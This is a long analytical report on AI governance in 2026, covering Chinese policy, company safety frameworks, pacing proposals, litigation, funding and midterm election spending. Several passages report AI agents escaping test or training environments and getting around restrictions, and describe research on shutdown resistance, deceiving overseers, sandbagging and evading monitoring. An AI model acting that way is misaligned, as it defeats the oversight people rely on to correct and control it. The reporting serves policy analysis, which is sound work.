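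Chinese officials have not concluded that China should slow AI development. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", in a speech that also called for innovation. When Anthropic's leaders urged a slower pace, the state-run *Global Times* attacked the proposal as a Cold War tactic. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, described two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and one from OpenAI, as threats to Chinese infrastructure and presented stronger Chinese security as the remedy.

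### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the same fear appeared in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The Chinese phrase, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but this ambiguity does not affect the reference to human survival.

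The passage is significant because *Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee, and its editors would be unlikely to publish a claim about human extinction that they thought the leadership would reject. Eleven days later, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), a shorter article on the journal's website, repeated the passage almost word for word. The website had already covered the subject after the Hugging Face breach, when Zhong Yan (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, reported Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans completely lose control of AI. Zhong also gave the opposing view of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, but wrote that more and more people see the danger as real.

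Still, an essay in *Qiushi* is not a Party decision or a regulation. Its warning about survival is one sentence in a long text, and it comes after deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives more space to poor countries' lack of access to AI and to American export controls. The essay proposes better monitoring, safety "red lines" and room for industry to experiment, among other remedies. It says international cooperation should begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would leave loss of control for later.

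The intended audience may also explain some of the wording. The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had recently set up in Shanghai. Warning of a danger that no country can handle alone helps China argue for an international body that it leads. Zhong had similarly cited the Hugging Face breach as proof that the American market-led approach neglects safety. That argument looked weaker in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the short Chinese account added little detail.

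The *Qiushi* essay is therefore good evidence that people inside the Party can now discuss extinction openly, but weak evidence that the government will act on the risk. Officials can cite it when applying for money to study loss of control, or when arguing for faster growth.

### What binds Chinese companies

Guidelines on AI agents issued in May 2026 come closer to imposing a duty. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, call on developers to improve how well they detect and block an agent's improper behaviour, and say that users should keep the final decision. They would cover both an agent that deletes a company's files against its owner's wishes and a much more capable system that resists shutdown. Guidelines can influence what developers build and what inspectors ask about, but they are weaker than a law with penalties.

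China's existing national legislation on AI is general. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to support AI research and strengthen the monitoring of AI risks, but it creates no specific duty to test for loss of control. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported.

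Chinese regulators can punish a company whose chatbot spreads forbidden political content, but so far there is no comparable public evidence that they can block a model's release because it might escape human control. Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from outside bodies but do not require them to. A broader AI law would put loss of control on a similar legal footing to forbidden speech only if it made such assessments compulsory or punished companies that neglected the danger.

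## Which dangers AI companies commit to test for

Before any law required it, the companies that build frontier models began to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they would test for. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each framework describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, how the company looks for them and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks are better evidence of a company's priorities than its chief executive's essays, because tests take staff and computing time, and a bad result can delay a product. But the companies wrote the frameworks themselves and can rewrite them, and Anthropic had revised its own eight times by July 2026.

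### Four lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous abilities into two groups. A model that crosses a threshold in a "tracked category" needs safeguards before release. "Research categories" cover abilities that OpenAI studies but can't yet measure well, or that matter mainly because they could weaken other safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a longer list, and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) has the shortest.

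| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Meta, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Threshold | Threshold |
| Hacking | Tracked | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold |
| Loss of control | Several research categories | Threshold for AI in high-stakes settings | Provisional thresholds | No threshold |
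| Manipulation of people | Removed | No threshold | Threshold | No threshold |
| Bias, job loss, dependence on chatbots | Outside the framework | Outside the framework | Outside the framework | Outside the framework |

The thresholds are fairly specific. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human help. OpenAI promises to stop developing such a model until the company has worked out adequate safeguards.

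None of the four thresholds on Anthropic's list concerns hacking, even though Mythos's hacking ability led the company to restrict access to it. A framework therefore doesn't list every danger a company will act on.

OpenAI has no single category for loss of control. It studies whether models can resist shutdown, deceive the people overseeing them or "sandbag", meaning perform differently in a safety test than in real use. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that hacking is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI reasons that a model able to break out of its test environment could defeat the monitoring that the other safeguards depend on. OpenAI's agents broke out of their constraints fifteen months after the company published this warning.

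### What the criteria leave out

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it took partly from Meta:

1. Plausible: someone can describe how the ability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow the ability closely.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
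5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI's severity threshold is much higher than the one in California's law. Anthropic gives no number but refers to existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Although none of the five criteria refers to a vision of the future, together they favour the sudden, enormous and unprecedented kind of danger described in the existential-risk vision. Biased hiring would probably fail the fourth criterion, because employers discriminated long before AI. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably fail the fifth, because it would build up over years and governments could soften it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is newer, but it develops slowly and is hard to measure.

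OpenAI says it sets a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Anthropic likewise leaves such concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. These are weaker commitments because a usage policy can forbid employers from using a model to discriminate, but it doesn't oblige the developer to delay releasing a model that prefers male applicants. Both companies publish results of bias tests, but neither framework specifies a result that would stop a release.

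In their frameworks, the companies have made their most demanding promises about dangers that have mostly not happened yet. This doesn't prove the charge that concern about extinction diverts attention from harms such as bias, because a company unconcerned about extinction might have done even less about bias.

### One category out, another in

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version in April 2025. It said the risks of persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm, and that it would deal with them through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of propaganda operations. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised a "sharper focus on the specific risks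 that matter most".

The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Propaganda is old, and it is hard to show that a chatbot changed an election, but researchers can measure persuasion, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done. Google DeepMind made the opposite choice five months later, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the evidence alone did not determine their choices.

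OpenAI must still assess large-scale manipulation, a form of persuasion, because it signed the EU's code of practice. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices, still based on the *Preparedness Framework*, fit the code and California's law.

Automated AI research, by contrast, gained priority. Anthropic added it as a threshold in October 2024, on the grounds that rapid advances could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In the same revision, it demoted models' ability to copy themselves and survive on their own from a threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests, because it had concluded that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not need stronger safeguards. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. It split up "model autonomy", tracked self-improvement and moved self-copying to the research list. Both companies' concern had shifted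 from models escaping on their own toward models speeding up the creation of their successors.

Anthropic's threshold has two versions. One is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and gets three times as much out of each unit. Its effective scale then grows ninefold, and doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

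$$3 \times 3 = 9 \qquad\qquad 9 \times 9 = 81$$

This threshold has been hard to apply. In July 2026 Anthropic added that it is not met if AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders have to rely on the company's forecast of its own research.

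### Why a company that fears AI builds it

The companies that promise abundance also warn of catastrophe. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes a future of "widespread flourishing" and adds that it is not guaranteed. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues that keeping people in control is "both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to place limits".

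The two visions fit together if people also believe that somebody will build powerful AI anyway. If AI can cure most diseases, delay means more deaths. If it can also escape control, a careless developer could destroy those benefits along with everything else. A careful company that stays ahead of its competitors therefore seems to speed up the benefits and reduce the danger. These beliefs support a safety agenda of building quickly, measuring the most severe dangers and keeping the most capable models with careful developers. The belief that others will build powerful AI matters most, because without that belief a serious fear of extinction would be a reason to stop.

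The first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group founded in Oxford. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company says in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have shown strong safety measures.

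The argument may be right, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use it, and if they all do, none will stop. In 2025, OpenAI allowed for a similar exception, saying it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both companies have nevertheless paused. OpenAI's August post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), said the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. In September, after an agent escaped a training environment, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for a time, "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its newest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes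 a delayed release, meant to improve safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), however, describes a delay to training, which would keep the model's abilities from growing. If only the release is delayed, the company can still use the model while customers wait.

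These pauses are some of the better evidence that fear of losing control affects what companies do, since delay costs money. But caution was also partly in the companies' own interest. The incidents had already brought questions from regulators, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so an undisclosed danger could have led to shareholder lawsuits.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who can be trusted to handle AI carefully. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that a future with widely distributed power is safer. In August 2026 Altman warned against a few powerful companies controlling AI. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reads this as a reference to Amodei. Someone who shares Altman's worry will want to give many people access to capable models, while someone more afraid of misuse will prefer to limit access to a small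 group of partners, as in the first release of Mythos.

### Do the lists protect the companies that write them?

Critics of the industry suspect that this agenda protects the companies already in the lead. They can point to a 2023 statement by Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The three called for strict oversight of future systems more powerful than any existing technology, a category that excluded the products OpenAI was then selling, and warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

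The companies reply that such a threshold spares small competitors. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should try not to burden smaller developers unnecessarily. This is a fair answer to the charge that safety rules are meant to crush start-ups, at least as long as the threshold stays high, but it does little to address the complaint that companies have steered scrutiny away from their current products.

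Companies also influence what counts as a danger. Barkett cites Ferretti's 2021 argument that governments have left too much AI oversight to companies because the companies have presented themselves as the only ones with enough technical knowledge. According to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union. The four risks that the EU's code singles out are very close to the four categories OpenAI chose in 2023: weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy. The resemblance may partly reflect advice from the same experts. Still, a government can adopt a company's list of risks, and the company then writes a new document to show that it complies.

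Campaigners who fear extinction object instead that testing for a danger is no safeguard if companies keep moving towards it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build its own successors.

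### Altman and Brockman's limits, and Kaplan's reply

An agreement among companies could remove the excuse that others will go ahead. Altman and Brockman proposed one in a post on 30 November 2026. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and could loosen them as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman propose that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

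OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that really came next, then over $N$ pieces

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

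Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing among eight equally likely options. $L$ is the model's loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5, although he says they show competitors where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares Anthropic's loss figures and offers to collaborate, but finds three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

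The first is that loss doesn't capture the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it would reach a limit sooner, even though it scores 137 to o3's 149.

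Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that a limit on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and says that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

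Both companies have an interest in the choice of measure, since a limit on one stage of training hurts a company more the more it relies on that stage. But outsiders have reached similar conclusions. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit but think other ways of slowing AI would work better. They note that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably predict ordinary text badly. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates from models with downloadable weights that capability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

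In this exchange, a shared fear led rival companies to publish commercially sensitive figures, which is stronger evidence of concern than a manifesto. The exchange has not yet produced a binding limit. The proposed measures also cover only how capable and controllable AI is, so a model could stay within every limit and still be biased or harm a vulnerable user.

### What the courts added

Lawsuits made the safety of vulnerable users a higher priority. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. The company announced parental controls within a week and introduced them in September. That same month the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they assessed their chatbots' effects on children. California then passed a law requiring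 operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Character.AI, a smaller company that a Florida mother had sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, announced the same month that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

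The timing suggests that legal pressure sped up these changes, but the concern predated the Raine lawsuit. OpenAI had already tested how its models responded to talk of self-harm, studied emotional use of ChatGPT with researchers at MIT, and withdrawn an update that made the chatbot too flattering.

Emotional reliance would probably not meet OpenAI's five criteria, yet the company now tests for it. Unlike safety frameworks, courts mainly consider whether a product harmed a particular person and whether the company should have prevented it. They cannot easily hear a case on behalf of people a future model might kill, so the frameworks cover dangers that lawsuits would address too late. Some harms fall outside both the frameworks and the lawsuits that AI developers face. An applicant rejected by biased software will usually sue the employer or the software's seller, and a worker who loses a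 job to AI generally has no claim against the company that built the model.

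## What philanthropists, states and political donors pay for

When neither a company's safety framework nor a lawsuit covers a harm, a foundation or government usually has to pay for work on it. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that predictions of doom shape funding priorities in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. They give no figures, but recent figures suggest that they are right about where much of the money goes.

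### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organization committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August.

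Ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur, launched a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) says the coalition aims to reduce the control that AI's wealthy developers have over how the technology evolves. Its members promised $500 million over five years. They also set up a shared fund, whose first grants are listed in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

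The table compares these sums with those of some smaller funders and two governments. The figures for Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are rough estimates from public information.

| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | 2024 | Technical AI safety, security, training and support for the field |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | Same |
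| Coefficient Giving | More than $1 billion expected | 2026 | Same |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million, then $350 million expected | 2025, 2026 | AI safety, mostly through advice to large donors |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million expected | 2026 | Biosecurity, cyber security, model safety, AI's effects on young people |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 2025 | Mostly existential risk from AI |
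| Humanity AI, all members | $500 million | Five years from late 2025 | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security |
| Humanity AI, shared fund | More than $18 million | 2026 | First grants, and an open call for proposals |
| British government | £200 million | 2025 Spending Review | AI Security Institute |
| British government | £1 billion | By 2030 | Public computing power for AI |
| Canadian government | C$50 million | 2024 budget | AI safety institute |
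| Canadian government | C$2 billion | 2024 budget | Computing power for AI |

Adding up the rows would give a misleading total because Longview mostly recommends gifts that other people make, and several funders support the same organisations. Commitments can also cover more than one year. Coefficient's grant-makers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress.

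Humanity AI's $500 million averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, and it also has to cover the arts and education. The member foundations will give most of it through their own separate grants. Some of them funded work on technology and rights before the coalition existed, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is new.

"Security" covers different problems in different rows of the table. The MacArthur Foundation's announcement of Humanity AI gives driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples. A biased lending model therefore counts as a security problem for Humanity AI but is outside the mandate of Britain's AI Security Institute.

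Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made AI risk a priority in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so the existential-risk vision explains that choice better than recent models do. Recent models do help to explain the growth in its AI risk funding since 2024. Coefficient says its staff now expect transformative AI sooner because of rapid progress, AI agents that write code and the revenue of the leading companies. It also expects new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. Its grants for global health and farm animals are increasing too, which is some evidence against the diversion charge, at least within its own budget.

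### How grants shape an agenda

The most direct method is to create an organisation. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Humanity AI gave $500,000 each to the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR.

Coefficient has also made it easier for a few people to act on their expectations about AI. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. This speed makes sense if transformative AI is only a few years away, but donors may have built a large field around an emergency that arrives much later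 than they expected. Coefficient thinks most of its work would still be worth doing in that case.

Training programmes shape the agenda more slowly, by supplying people. ML4Good, which runs courses in AI safety, says about 150 of its roughly 400 alumni now work in the field. Some work at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials who took the same course are likely to recognise the same dangers, but people who already fear those dangers are also more likely to apply.

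Funders decide which questions to support when they write a call for proposals. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises a Coefficient call worth $10 million to $30 million on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. An economist who studies how those countries could cope with AI's risks can apply. The call excludes projects to build new AI tools for specific health problems, so a doctor with an idea for a diagnostic app cannot. Humanity AI planned a $10 million call on the principle that the communities closest to AI's impact often have the clearest vision of a fairer future. That principle would favour a tenants' group complaining about screening software over a laboratory that studies deceptive models.

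These grants don't prove that the money changed what anyone thinks. A funded researcher may have switched subjects to win the grant or already wanted to do the same work. It would help to know what narrowly rejected applicants went on to study. Coefficient says it turns down many good proposals, so such applicants exist, but funders rarely publish their names.

### Funded fellows in Washington

Paying for staff inside government is more controversial. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had helped to start, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that the fellows would focus lawmakers on speculative catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. They pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI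 $30 million in 2017 and that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied directing the fellows' policy work.

That December, Politico described a similar scheme in which Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress was short of technical expertise, and offices accepted it from whoever would pay. In both cases the reporting established who funded the fellows. It is much harder to establish whether a fellow added a clause to a bill or talked a senator out of one.

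The evidence of influence is stronger for President Biden's AI order. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often advises the government, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Politico reported that RAND researchers helped draft parts of the order, including the reporting rules for frontier models. This links people the funder supported to specific provisions. But officials may have sought RAND's advice because they were already worried, and might have written similar rules with someone else's help. The influence was also fragile, since Trump revoked the order within fifteen months.

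Coefficient has kept building its presence in Washington. It recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there.

### Public money

Governments spend far more on building and spreading AI than on making it safe. Canada's 2024 budget included a C$2.4 billion AI package, with C$2 billion for computing power and C$300 million to help companies develop and adopt AI. The new safety institute got C$50 million, about 2 percent of the total. In Britain, the £1 billion for public computing power is five times the AI Security Institute's £200 million, and the government promised up to £750 million more for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

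This fits the economic-revolution vision, but the ratio makes ministers seem less worried about safety than they are. Computers cost more than testers, and safety researchers can also use public computers. Much of a state's safety work also costs it little, because the law makes companies pay for the tests.

The British institute's grants changed in subject and became larger. Its first large call, in October 2024, was for research on "systemic" safety, such as how to protect people from deepfakes and what happens when AI fails unexpectedly in finance. The first round offered about £4 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. In July 2025, five months after changing its name, the institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on a more distant danger, the loss of human control over AI systems. Individual grants could reach £1 million.

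The Alignment Project has both public and private funding. Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic were among its first backers. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The companies may have joined because they need the research, but their support also gives them a connection with the institute that tests their models. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution is several times larger than the whole fund.

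### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on the November 2026 US midterm elections to influence how Congress regulates AI. Both used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws, including the kind that Trump's December 2025 order attacked. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Marc Andreessen, who wrote the techno-optimist manifesto, gave $25 million himself. Brockman's role is harder to fit into one vision, because he and Altman proposed their limits on AI only weeks after the election. He may prefer that companies agree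 on limits among themselves rather than follow rules made in fifty states.

Public First wants stronger safeguards. Koltai reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, which passed about $24 million to three super PACs. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees the rest of its money for campaigns.

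The researcher Molly White told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). The spending is consistent with both the companies' differing views on safety and their rivalry.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Meta and Google were the main sources of more than $20 million for state races by August, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

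### What voters saw

Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" (Trump's movement) and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. In Texas, AI-linked groups with names such as Defending Our Values PAC spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven candidates, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

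The groups presumably thought that voters cared more about Trump than about AI, or that an advertisement praising AI would do harm. Either way, these videos did little to spread any vision of AI's future. Voters who liked them had no way of knowing that the sponsors wanted to change AI law.

Some messages did mention AI. WIRED (2026) reported that Build American AI, a group tied to a pro-industry super PAC, offered to pay influencers to talk about beating China. One sample script ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" In Kansas, a conservative group promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

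Democratic candidates ran many more advertisements about the technology industry than in earlier elections. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or state governor in which the Democratic side used such messages, spending perhaps $60 million on them. From 2020 to 2024 it had found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. The organisation campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using these messages, so it has a reason to count generously. Its total includes advertisements about tax breaks and Trump's donors as well as AI.

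The most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers, its use to deny health coverage, or its effects on children. Campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, so these choices are decent evidence that voters worry much more about present harms and household bills than about extinction.

### What the money bought

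Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. The groups then became cautious, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The table combines results from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

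| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
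| Colorado's 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |

Leading the Future could claim Bores's defeat as a victory, but the winner, Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not chosen an opponent of regulation. Bores lost despite having far more AI money behind him than against him. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", which suggests that ties to the industry had become a liability. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

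The election was an imperfect test of either side's position on AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but some of them would probably have lost without any AI money. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This is clearer evidence of hostility to the industry's expansion, though voters worried about their electricity bills may have no opinion on how to test frontier models.

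Counts of winning candidates are even less reliable, because groups can raise their success rate by backing people who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general election money on safe seats. A group may give to a sure winner to buy goodwill after the election.

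Official records don't always show where the money ended up. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes the Campaign Legal Center's complaint against Leading the Future's two main spending groups. The center alleges that each group sent more than 90 percent of its spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day. The public could see the spending but not which firms had made the advertisements.

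The records also don't show deterrence. A member of Congress who saw millions of dollars spent on the campaign against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, without anyone spending money in that member's district. One way to look for this effect would be to compare members' positions on state AI laws before and after the New York primary, especially among those with a serious challenger in their next election.

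## Experiments and polls on how people respond to each vision

Political scientists and campaigners have tested messages about AI on ordinary people and American state legislators by randomly assigning them different messages to read and comparing what they then think or do. These experiments can isolate a message's effect. Election results can't, because voters are also judging prices, parties and the president. Some of the experimental findings bear directly on the charge that people who warn of future catastrophe divert attention from AI's present harms.

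### The diversion charge, claim by claim

Critics often state the charge in a sentence or two, but it combines several claims. Kayser-Bril, who writes for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that follows automated decision-making in Europe, makes three:

1. Executives of AI companies warn of extinction because the warnings serve their business.
2. The warnings draw politicians' and journalists' attention away from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes.
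3. Governments therefore do less about those harms and rely more on the companies to control their own products.

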